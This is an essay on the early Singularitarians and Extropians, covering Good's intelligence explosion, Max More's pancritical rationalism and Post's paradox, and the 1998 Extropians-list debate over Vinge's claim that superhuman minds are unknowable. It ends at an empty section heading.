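# Rationalism among the early Singularitarians and their views on intelligence

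## Who the early Singularitarians were and what they meant by rationality

The early Singularitarians were a small online community, active from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, that wanted to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. They called the creation of such an intelligence, and the change that would follow it, the Singularity. They met mostly on a few email lists. They also cared a great deal about reasoning well, and the blogs some of them started near the end of this period gave rise to the present-day rationalist community. These two interests were in tension, because many Singularitarians believed that humans could not understand a superhuman mind.

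### The intelligence explosion

The idea at the root of the movement appeared in a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

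Good's argument explains how improvement could be self-reinforcing, but not how far or how fast it would go. Suppose the first machine gains 10 units of design ability over its makers, its successor gains 5 more, the next 2.5, and so on. The total gain levels off at 20. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps rising until it reaches physical limits. Good assumed the second pattern. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularitarians' most prolific writer, were still debating that assumption in 2008.

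Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean the point when minds greater than ours appear, extrapolation fails, and humans can no longer understand the world.

### The Extropians and the word "Singularitarian"

The Singularitarians came out of the Extropians, a movement of the 1990s with libertarian politics and great faith in technology. Extropians were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to overcome the limits of biology, including ageing and death. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, the philosopher Max More began publishing the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with a partner, Bell, in 1990. The institute's email list followed in 1991.

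The Observer (1995), a British newspaper, ran a cover story on the Extropians. Its reporter found the free-market ideas of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek mixed with chaos theory, comic books, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). The group had T-shirts, a special handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!" Some members took new names as a step towards transforming themselves. Max O'Connor, for example, became Max More. The email list still attracted some highly accomplished people. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the programmer Hal Finney among its members.

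Another Extropian with an adopted name, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity, but he did little with the word. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer born in 1979, put the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online in 1996, at seventeen. When he later decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky told this story himself in a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term.

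In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from a believer in the idea of the Singularity to an active advocate of the event. He defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so someone who merely thought the event possible or probable no longer qualified. He had already been using the word this way for some months. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the announcement of a new mailing list, described Singularitarians as people interested in bringing the Singularity about as fast as possible.

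The change demanded more of members' reasoning because activists, unlike believers who can simply wait for the Singularity, need a plan and have to predict its effects.

In September 2000 John Smart asked for a formal vote on whether to say "Singularians" instead of "Singularitarians", and another correspondent jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, told the second correspondent to wash his mouth out with soap and insisted that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. The word later came closer again to describing what a person believes. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion, possibly a joke, that the original activists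 relabel themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

### Two lists, an institute and two blogs

The Singularitarian mailing list opened on 11 April 1999. Its charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a mistake, because 11 March was a Thursday that year and Yudkowsky did not announce the list until 5 April. According to Yudkowsky, Extropians had complained that their list had too little practical discussion, too few people with the means to act and too many poor posts. He wanted the new list for projects, money and advice, and directed debate about the Singularity itself back to the Extropians.

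On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published the *Principles* and a long strategy document, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The plan was to use open-source development to start an AI industry, and to reach the Singularity from there. The target date was 2010 if work began soon.

SL4 followed a month later, as a list for the kind of talk that Yudkowsky had kept off the first one. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's ranking of ideas about the future by how much they shock people. Superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in general thinking ability, belonged at level four. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that a person's level depended on which ideas they could consider calmly, not just which ones they had heard of. Someone at level two, for example, can contemplate exploring the galaxy "without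 turning a hair".

Sources disagree about when the SL4 mailing list began. The LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* dates it to "around 2001", which is too late. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000, and surviving messages fit that date. At the start of April, Greg A (2000), the head of a technology company, replied on the list to a message another subscriber had sent on 12 March.

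Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky wrote in a note to *The Plan to Singularity*, then about half a year old, that the institute's creation had made much of the plan obsolete.

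Over the next few years Yudkowsky grew impatient with how other people on SL4 reasoned. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a subscriber, describes how the subscriber failed at some basic reasoning with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and how Yudkowsky was so frustrated that he wrote a guide to the theorem. In November 2006 he and Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. His posts there became the first material for LessWrong, a community blog on the same subject. Some accounts date LessWrong to February 2009 and others, such as the EA Forum's, to early March. A test version was running by 26 February, and general posting opened on 5 March.

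### What survives, and who wrote it

The largest part of the surviving record is the archive of the Extropians list, which holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects as varied as Mars and morality. The list's first five years are missing because nobody kept an archive. In its early days, only paying members could read the list, and they were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

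Only a handful of the Singularitarians' own manifestos, plans and charters remain from the founding years, and Yudkowsky wrote nearly all of them. Gordon Worley edited one of the few exceptions, *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, a page of short answers. Posts to the 1999 list were semi-confidential unless the sender marked them as public, and in *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) was considering at most a weekly summary for outsiders, with the names removed.

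Claims about what "the Singularitarians believed" often rest mainly on Yudkowsky's own writing. He was also trying to influence the people he described. The *Principles* lists among its purposes making it easier to say "Singularitarians believe" and, to some extent, shaping Singularitarians by shaping the idea. It is therefore good evidence of the standards he proposed, but much weaker evidence that anyone else lived by them. This makes the messages in which other people argue back valuable, even though there are few of them.

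### Rationality

The early Singularitarians' rationalism was a commitment to improving one's own reasoning by explicit standards, and they valued experiment and observation highly. Their rationalism differed from that of Descartes and Leibniz, who held that reason alone, without the senses, can discover substantial truths about the world.

An exchange from October 2000 gives some idea of why they wanted such standards. Alex Future Bokov suggested that Extropians and New Age believers were equally comfortable with fantastic ideas, but that Extropians were disciplined by rational, critical thinking. Yudkowsky joked that New Agers weren't even comfortable with fantastic ideas, since pyramids still impressed them, and put their shock level at about minus three. Bokov's remark still reflected a real worry, because people who expected machines to outthink humanity, perhaps within ten years, needed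 some way to tell their own outlandish beliefs from other people's.

LessWrong writers came to divide rationality into two kinds, a distinction that also helps in reading the older texts. Epistemic rationality is forming true beliefs, and instrumental rationality is achieving one's goals, whatever they are. True beliefs usually help people achieve their goals, but not always. For example, an inventor who greatly overestimates her chances may be the only one stubborn enough to finish.

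Two further ideas gave these aims a numerical form. The first is that a probability can be a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person holds a claim, given what that person knows. In a casino, a probability can also stand for a frequency, such as how often the ball lands on red over thousands of spins. But nobody can count frequencies for an event that has never happened, such as the Singularity. To be consistent, someone in 2000 who gave 0.3 to "the Singularity will happen by 2010" had to give 0.7 to its denial, and should have considered odds of 7 to 3 against it fair for a bet. Good was a leading advocate of this interpretation of probability.

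The second idea is expected value, which turns beliefs into choices. One lists the possible outcomes of an action, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500 has an expected value of 0.1 × $500 = $50, so it is worth buying at $40, at least for someone who cares only about average winnings. The probabilities come from epistemic rationality and the values from the person's goals.

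### Reasoning about minds beyond understanding

The same expected-value calculation is hard to do when the action is creating a superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks two outcomes are equally likely, one worth 100 and the other of unknown value *x*. The expected value is 50 + 0.5*x*, which is positive if *x* is above −100 and negative if it is below. Studying the known outcome more carefully can't settle which. If superhuman minds are beyond human understanding, then the value of every outcome is unknown, and the probabilities are no more certain. Experience couldn't correct the guesses either, because nobody had ever encountered such a mind.

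It is hard for people to reason carefully about minds they believe they cannot understand. Yudkowsky's activist definition of a Singularitarian made this problem worse, because it required believing that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, which is a judgement about the results of creating it.

In a September 1998 message included in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hal Finney suggested that humans might be able to draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans, our superhuman successors, will behave, even if we can't imagine their mental lives. He compared this to lice, fleas, ants and roaches, which understand very little of human behaviour but have long thrived alongside people because their simple models capture the few aspects that matter to them. His point seems right, since understanding comes in degrees and a plan may need only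 a little of it. But the insects got their models from natural selection, over many generations in which those with bad models died, whereas the Singularitarians would have to get theirs by argument before the first posthuman existed.

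## Max More's pancritical rationalism

If the Singularitarians had to learn about posthumans by argument, before any existed, they needed some idea of when an argument is good enough to act on. The Extropians already had one in pancritical rationalism, which Max More recommended in an essay he presented at their EXTRO 1 conference in 1994. Pancritical rationalism holds that no belief is ever finally justified and that every belief, including pancritical rationalism itself, stays open to criticism.

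### Why reasons run out

Suppose a woman believes that computers will keep getting faster. When a friend asks why, she answers that they have done so for decades. The friend then asks why the past should be a guide to the future. The friend can question every answer she gives, so her reasons must either go on forever, come back to something she has already said, or stop at something she assumes.

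In *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism*, Lam (2007) finds this argument in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that people should suspend judgement about everything, which hardly anyone can do in practice. Fideists, who put faith before reason in matters such as religion, concluded instead that people may simply commit themselves to a belief. If a rationalist objects, the fideist can answer "you too", because the rationalist's trust in reason also rests on an assumption.

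The philosopher Karl Popper thought the mistake was to ask for justification at all. The rule "discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support" fails its own test, since neither argument nor experience can support it. Popper proposed that people should guess and then try to refute their guesses. A false prediction refutes the theory that implies it, although true predictions can't prove a theory. For example, one punctual bus refutes the claim that the number 12 is always late. People can provisionally accept a guess that survives such tests, but Popper didn't think survival made it certain, or even probable. In a 2001 message to the Extropians list, Chris Hibbert explained that Popper had replaced the question "How do we know anything?" with something closer to "How should we decide what to believe?"

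Because argument only persuades people who have already decided to listen to it, Popper still conceded to the fideists in 1945 that the rationalist starts from "an irrational faith in reason". His student W. W. Bartley thought that this concession was enough to make the "you too" reply succeed. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley argued that rationalists should hold all their positions open to criticism, including their trust in argument. They then need no faith in reason, because they don't claim to have justified it. They claim only that it has survived criticism so far, and that they would listen if someone found a fault in it.

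In *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, Agassi (2012) recalls that Bartley called Popper a fideist and that their dispute caused ill feeling. Their views may have been fairly close. According to the web page *Pancritical rationalism*, Popper had already written in the first edition of his 1945 book that any assumption can in principle be criticised. In *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism*, Taliga (2026) points out that Popper also softened another passage after discussions with Bartley. The first edition based critical rationalism on "an irrational decision, or upon faith in reason", while later editions trace it to an "(at least tentative) act of faith".

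### More's version for Extropians

More called his essay "Pancritical Rationalism: An Extropic Metacontext for Memetic Progress". "Memetic" refers to memes, ideas viewed as copying themselves from mind to mind. In *Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism*, a critic's reply to the essay, Cannon (2011) writes that More began by using Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, as a warning. Objectivists officially opposed dogma and told one another to check their premises, but More thought they became true believers suffering from "a hardening of the orthodoxies" because they treated their system as complete. The warning was relevant to Extropians, many of whom admired Rand.

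More also answered the worry that people who question everything will never get anything done. He argued that people can be convinced of something without being dogmatic about it. For example, a pancritical rationalist doesn't rule out in principle that someone implanted all our memories a few moments ago, but needn't take the idea seriously in practice.

Cannon, a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, objected that acting on unproven premises is itself a kind of faith. He and More mostly disagree about what "faith" means. Cannon uses it to mean trust that is no blinder than necessary, whereas More meant a fixed belief that lacks evidence or goes against it. More's provisional trust in reason therefore counts as faith only by Cannon's definition.

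The ideas in the essay also shaped the Extropians' manifesto. In the 1995 version, More had placed his remarks about reason under the heading of self-transformation, but in *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0, More (1998) made "Rational Thinking" one of seven principles. "We accept no final intellectual authorities," he wrote, adding that no person, institution, book or single principle could be the standard of truth. He did not regard the manifesto itself as final either. Extropians were to admit errors readily and give little weight to claims that nobody can check. They could learn from their feelings, but were to regard them as unconscious information processing of uncertain accuracy.

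### "The unknown will yield to the ingenious mind"

More ended the manifesto's first principle, on perpetual progress, by declaring that no mystery is sacred, that people may question every limit, and that "the unknown will yield to the ingenious mind". The line was already in the 1995 version, and More (2003) kept it in *Principles of Extropy*.

The idea that human ingenuity can solve any mystery is hard to reconcile with the unknowability claim that humans cannot understand or predict superhuman minds or the world they would make. If that claim is true, superhuman minds are at least one mystery that human ingenuity cannot solve.

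One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the ingenious mind need not be a present-day human one. Max More thought of humanity as a transitional stage, and Extropians hoped to enhance their own intelligence. An enhanced person might understand things that we can't. But this didn't help the Singularitarians, who had to use the minds they already had to decide whether to create a superintelligence.

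More's optimism doesn't follow from pancritical rationalism either. The theory allows people to question any supposed limit, but it doesn't imply that every limit will be overcome. Popper argued that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. Lam pairs this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If Hayek was right, no brain can fully explain something as complex as itself, let alone a more complex superintelligence. Popper and Hayek were both on More's reading list, and More wrote in the same manifesto that no group of experts can understand and control the endless complexity of an economy.

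Hayek's argument rules out only a full explanation, though. An economist who can't trace every trade can still predict that a strict cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats to rent. A pancritical rationalist should therefore treat the unknowability claim as one more conjecture. A single successful prediction would refute its strongest form, that humans can predict nothing about superhuman minds, but nobody could check the prediction until such a mind existed. More's advice to give little weight to uncheckable claims counts against both confident descriptions of the posthuman world and confidence that such descriptions are impossible.

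### A charge of circularity

On 12 February 1997, in a thread on the Extropians list called *Re: RELIGION: The meaning of Life*, Gregory Houston argued that pancritical rationalism had moved all authority to reason rather than getting rid of it, and that reason had become a kind of god. He said people could criticise rationality only by using rationality, and asked, "Is this not circular?"

More replied the next day that there was no circle, "only a spiral of argumentation". He wrote that rationality is a procedure people can refine by applying it to itself. Houston was doing that by arguing against it.

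More was right that it can be useful to apply reason to itself. Reason can't justify itself without assuming what it is supposed to establish, but it can still find faults in its own standards. For centuries many philosophers thought that self-evidence guaranteed truth, and Euclid's geometry was their best example. Careful reasoning discredited that standard when mathematicians constructed other geometries and whether space fits Euclid's became a question for physics.

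But Houston's objection still has some force against the most basic rules. Cíntora (2024) argues in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* that nobody can criticise the value of argument without arguing, or criticise the minimum of logic that criticism needs without relying on it. Bartley called the value of argument an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument. In a later essay, *Take Nothing on Faith*, More insists that even the principles of logic are open to question, but he jokingly wishes "good luck" to anyone who tries to construct an argument without them, which comes close to conceding the point. Still, these rules differ from a dogma, because dogmatists refuse to hear objections that other people can state, while it is hard to see how anyone could state an objection to the basic rules of logic.

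Houston also suggested giving up truth as a goal and aiming for whatever is most useful. More replied by asking whether it is *true* that one idea is more useful than another. This is a good answer, because anyone who compares the usefulness of ideas is making claims that can be true or false.

### Post's paradox

The philosopher John Post raised a more precise objection. It concerns two statements:

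A: Every position is open to criticism.

B: Statement A is open to criticism.

B follows from A, since A is itself a position. Suppose someone shows that B is false. Then A must also be false, because A implies B. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising A, so A is open to criticism and B is true. Any successful criticism of B therefore proves B. If nobody can successfully criticise B, then B is a position that isn't open to criticism, and A is false.

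Taliga compares this to the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false". However, the liar sentence seems unable to be either true or false, while here B can be true and A false without contradiction. That outcome is a problem for Bartley's theory, which depends on A.

Bartley made several replies. Long excerpts from them appear in a forum post by Jlsperanza (2015), in *The retreat to commitment*. One reply was that B has too little content to serve as a dogma, because nobody could use it to justify anything else. This is true, so a fideist gains very little from the paradox, but the reply doesn't explain how A could be true.

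He also accused Post of replacing his position with its converse. Bartley had claimed that people may rationally hold any position that they keep open to criticism and that survives it. Post took him to claim that every rational position is open to criticism, which doesn't follow, just as "all dogs are animals" doesn't imply that all animals are dogs. The logic is correct, but the defence is weak, because Bartley had defined a pancritical rationalist as someone who holds *all* positions open to criticism, so Post could restate the paradox to fit that definition.

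Bartley's best reply was that "open to criticism" doesn't mean "possibly false". Nobody could show that 7 + 5 is not 12, but people can still examine the sum, ask for a proof and look for mistakes in it. If being open to criticism required being possibly false, A would already be false without Post's argument. *A Pancritical Paradox?* (2011), whose writer remained dissatisfied with Bartley's answer, restates the paradox in terms of what is "possibly false", the reading Bartley rejected.

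Taliga has since made the reply more exact. To criticise B is to argue that it is false, and such an argument can fail, so B can be both open to criticism and true. This removes the paradox, as Cíntora accepts. But it also makes "everything is open to criticism" a much weaker claim, which means only that people can raise objections to anything, whether or not those objections could ever succeed.

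Cíntora thinks that the weaker theory is too permissive. A creationist could consider every objection to a literal reading of Genesis and answer each by inventing a new assumption. Dan Fabulich had made a similar complaint on the Extropians' list in January 1997, saying that pancritical rationalism left plenty of room for religion, as long as the religion's idea of spirituality was internally consistent. Taliga calls the creationist's method "fake criticism", since real criticism tries to refute a view rather than rescue it. He adds that real criticism requires certain values, such as caring about truth and stating an opponent's view fairly. He seems right, but this means that openness to criticism isn't enough to make someone rational.

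### Treating "superintelligence is coming soon" as a conjecture

Suppose that in 2000 a Singularitarian believes that superintelligence is coming soon. A pancritical rationalist would ask her what could show that she was wrong, rather than ask her to prove that she was right. Since "soon" is too vague to be shown wrong, she might then settle on 2010, the target date in Yudkowsky's plan.

Next he would look at what else her belief commits her to. Perhaps she assumes that computers will keep getting faster, that fast enough hardware will make a general intelligence possible, and that programmers will know how to write the software. He can criticise each assumption separately. More, for instance, doubted that a Singularity would come fast. She might also predict that by 2005 a program will be able to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. If no program can by then, at least one of her assumptions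 is false, although the failure doesn't show which.

She may change her mind about the date, but if she moves it to 2020 just because 2010 now looks unlikely, she is protecting her belief as the creationist does. If she moves it because software has turned out to be harder than hardware, and says what progress she now expects by 2010, she has learned something and given her critics a new claim to test.

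People cannot safely test every belief by trial and error, because some errors are too destructive to make even once. Cannon asks whether we should test hypotheses about how best to annihilate the Earth, and suggests simulations as a possible substitute. The belief that a superintelligence will be harmless has the same problem, because people who tested it by building one might not survive to learn from the result.

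The theory also leaves out how confident to be in a belief. In 2000, neither "superintelligence will arrive by 2010" nor "superintelligence will not arrive before 2100" had been refuted. A pancritical rationalist could keep both open to criticism and still not know which to act on. Suppose that preparing for superintelligence uses 10 units of resources and brings a benefit worth 100 units if it arrives by 2010, and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives arrival by 2010 a probability of 0.6 expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units by preparing, while someone who gives it 0.02 expects to lose 8. The first person should therefore prepare and the second shouldn't, even if they are equally willing to listen to objections.

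*Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* (2007) begins by distinguishing openness from confidence, using the case of two people who hold the same belief equally strongly. One will never give it up, while the other would reconsider it in the light of criticism. The second person is more likely to correct a mistake, but if they both hold the belief far more strongly than the evidence justifies, both are overconfident today.

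In *Take Nothing on Faith*, More asks rationalists to stay open to revising their beliefs and also to match the strength of those beliefs to the strength of the evidence. The second requirement fills the gap, but it departs from Popper, who denied that surviving tests makes a theory probable. The LessWrong post *Pancritical Rationalism Can Apply to Preferences and Behavior* tried to solve a problem that its writer eventually decided Bayes' rule eliminates entirely. That conclusion goes too far, because a rule for revising beliefs doesn't help someone who refuses to look at the evidence.

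## The 1998 debate on whether superhuman minds are unknowable

In September 1998, members of the Extropians list spent two weeks criticising the claim that superhuman minds are unknowable. Vinge, who had popularised the claim, answered them. He retreated to a weaker version but never quite gave up the stronger one. The outcome mattered to the people who would soon call themselves Singularitarians, because nobody can sensibly work towards an event whose results are completely unknowable.

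### Vinge's argument

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new intelligence might be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person closely linked to a machine, or a person with a biologically improved brain.

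He then argued that such minds would speed up progress enormously. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, so a bad design has to die out before a better one can replace it. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Minds that ran these simulations much faster would outpace us as we outpaced the animals, and they would also invent still smarter minds.

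At that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. They could once set incomprehensible civilisations millions of years in the future, but now, when they extrapolated carefully, they soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

Speed alone would not make a mind incomprehensible. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, lasting selves would not fit such minds.

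The essay uses rabbits, robins and chimpanzees as examples of animals that cannot use people as tools, but the 1998 debate focused on a comparison with goldfish. Hanson quoted Vinge as holding that we are to posthumans as goldfish are to us, "permanently clueless" about their world. Vinge had made the claim just as strongly to *Wired* magazine. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) reported him saying that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

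This argument is weak because the failure of existing models does not by itself make the future unknowable. When the physics of 1900 failed to describe atoms, physicists built a new theory that did. Vinge's essay itself makes many predictions about life beyond the wall, such as that superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and that nobody could keep them locked up for long. To conclude that the future is unknowable, he needed to show that people could not form new models, and his only support for that was the comparison with animals.

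### Hanson's invitation

Hanson thought discussions of the Singularity covered too many ideas to examine any one properly, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all 34, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who did not comment. Thirteen people commented, including the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Bostrom, More, Hanson himself and Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list.

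The commentators surprised Vinge. Most people he had talked to before doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind, but this group largely accepted that one could. They most often criticised the claim that superhuman minds are unknowable.

### Goldfish and abstraction

Hanson argued that the goldfish comparison assumes a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought this ignored most of what computer scientists and psychologists had learned about minds. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, but humans can think abstractly. At some point our ancestors acquired general language, perhaps to keep track of who had said what about whom in large tribes. A creature with general language can describe things it has never met, including minds unlike its own. How well one mind understands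 the general nature of another therefore depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds.

On this view, even a computer program with very little intelligence can be a better student than a goldfish if someone explains things to it in enough detail. Hanson added that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

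Hanson based his line between humans and goldfish on theories of logic, language and computation. These separate general systems, which can express almost any claim and eventually compute a huge range of results, from narrow ones that can't, and humans are on the general side. Vinge could have replied that there may be a further ability, as far above abstraction as abstraction is above anything a goldfish does, and that we may be as unaware of lacking it as goldfish are of what they lack. Nobody can rule this out, but the only support for it is the analogy. In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He offered some considerations behind his contrary intuition, and conceded that several depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like.

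But Hanson's argument is also limited, because it supports only the hope of understanding the general nature of a superhuman mind. People could have that understanding and still be unable to predict much of what the mind would do, just as someone may understand very well how novelists work and have no idea what the next great novel will be about.

### What insects know about people

Finney made his comparison with insects, described earlier as a reason to hope for simple conclusions about posthumans, in response to the same analogy. He first posted it in July 1998 and sent it again on 7 September. He argued that it is a little unfair to say insects can't understand us, because insects probably don't understand anything. A fair comparison needs something insects do have, and Finney chose the model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests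 when it needs to. The question is then whether that model breaks down when the butterfly meets a person.

Finney answered that it works about as well as it does elsewhere. The butterfly flies away from people as it would from any large animal, which is sensible because some people do try to catch butterflies. He suggested that Hanson's attempts to reason about posthumans from general principles of evolution might be a human equivalent.

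The example shows that a creature can have a useful model of a mind far beyond its own. However, the butterfly's model treats a person as just another large animal and includes nothing about insecticide or motorways. It works only where people resemble the things butterflies evolved to deal with. Our simple models of posthumans may also fail when posthumans do something new, and those new things could well decide whether we survive.

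### Why steer what nobody can predict?

Bostrom began his comment, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), by separating three ideas that people had been calling "the singularity". "Verticality" is a time when technology develops extremely fast, "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, and "Unpredictability" is a moment after which no forecast is possible, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but any of them could be true without the others. Bostrom found the first two plausible and doubted the third.

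He pointed out that Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that no one *could* know more about the later world than we do now. If that were so, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since we could not anticipate how anything we do now would affect the world after it.

The expected-value rule makes the argument exact. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take a precaution, and let *o* stand for each possible world after the Singularity and *v*(*o*) for its value. The benefit of the precaution is

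benefit = Σ [P(*o* given the precaution) − P(*o* without it)] × *v*(*o*)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible worlds. If our actions tell us nothing about what will follow, the two probabilities are the same for every *o*, each bracket is zero, and so is the benefit. Even a cheap precaution would be a waste. But suppose that the precaution raises the chance of a world worth 100 from 0.50 to 0.51, and that the alternative is worth 0. The benefit is then 0.01 × 100 = 1. A person who wants to steer therefore doesn't need a detailed picture of the future, only some reason to think that one action makes a good result a little more likely than another.

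Bostrom's argument doesn't prove that Unpredictability is false, since a discouraging claim can be true, but it shows that nobody can consistently believe it and also try to improve the outcome. Some Extropians were trying to improve the outcome while believing it. In 1997 Dan Clemmensen had proposed on the list that they bring about the Singularity before anyone learned to design "evil goo", a destructive product of nanotechnology. In the same message he defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. But preferring the Singularity to the goo requires predicting that it will be better. Clemmensen could avoid the inconsistency only if the goo were the worst possible outcome, and Vinge had warned in his essay that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility.

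Bostrom replied that Clemmensen's definition made the Singularity depend on the observer. By that definition, if Bostrom found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the far future, there would be no Singularity for him, however fast machines improved. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon" instead, partly so people would be less likely to use it as an excuse to close their minds.

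Vinge didn't consistently believe in Unpredictability either. He wrote in 1993 that although nobody could prevent the Singularity, people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so to make things less hostile than they might have been. He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small push. He admitted that the right push might not be obvious, but he still assumed that some pushes were better than others.

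### Some attempts at prediction

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents were competing, he thought economics should predict some of their behaviour. He also proposed the "track hypothesis", which holds that a superintelligence will have great power to make the world fit its values, and that it will share its makers' values unless they blunder. To forecast the later world, one should therefore ask what the builders of the first superintelligence are likely to want.

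All of this depends on the makers not blundering. Bostrom treated the wrong values as the result of a serious mistake, and mentioned a machine devoted to making park benches as a possible though strange case. If such mistakes are easy to make, we can't predict much about what the builders will get from knowing what they want. He also cautioned that even people who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter does that, or imagine what the pleasure would feel like. In that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still predict many useful things about them.

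Nielsen argued that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could give Clinton a high probability. A future is completely unpredictable only if we have to give every possibility the same probability, and Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that about a world run by machines.

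Most of his own examples were limits on what machines can do. Relativity makes it very likely that no machine, however clever, will send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts available since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. People can therefore learn the limits on future machines without knowing how anyone will build them.

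These are good examples of knowledge about superhuman minds, but they don't count against Unpredictability as Bostrom defined it, because his definition made an exception for physics. They also don't help much with what most people want to know. We can know that a superintelligence can't travel faster than light without knowing whether it will leave us alone. Nielsen partly conceded this when he called such limits "arguably not so interesting" and said he wasn't sure how much anyone could forecast about politics or economics.

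### "The Will of God"

The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg worried that the unknowability claim cut discussions short. He wrote that many end when someone says nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end them by saying "It is the Will of God". Two other commentators, Hanson and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, quoted the remark. Hanson added that Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers.

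Some true statements rightly end an inquiry. Mathematicians stopped looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass once one of them had proved that no such method exists. Those who said that nobody could predict anything relied on an analogy with fish, not a proof. Sandberg's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of how people argued, but it is not evidence that the future is knowable.

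Vinge sided with the people who wanted to keep discussing superhuman minds, though he didn't rebuke anyone. He enjoyed speculating about such minds despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and he thought this speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the Singularity came slowly.

### More on the speed of change

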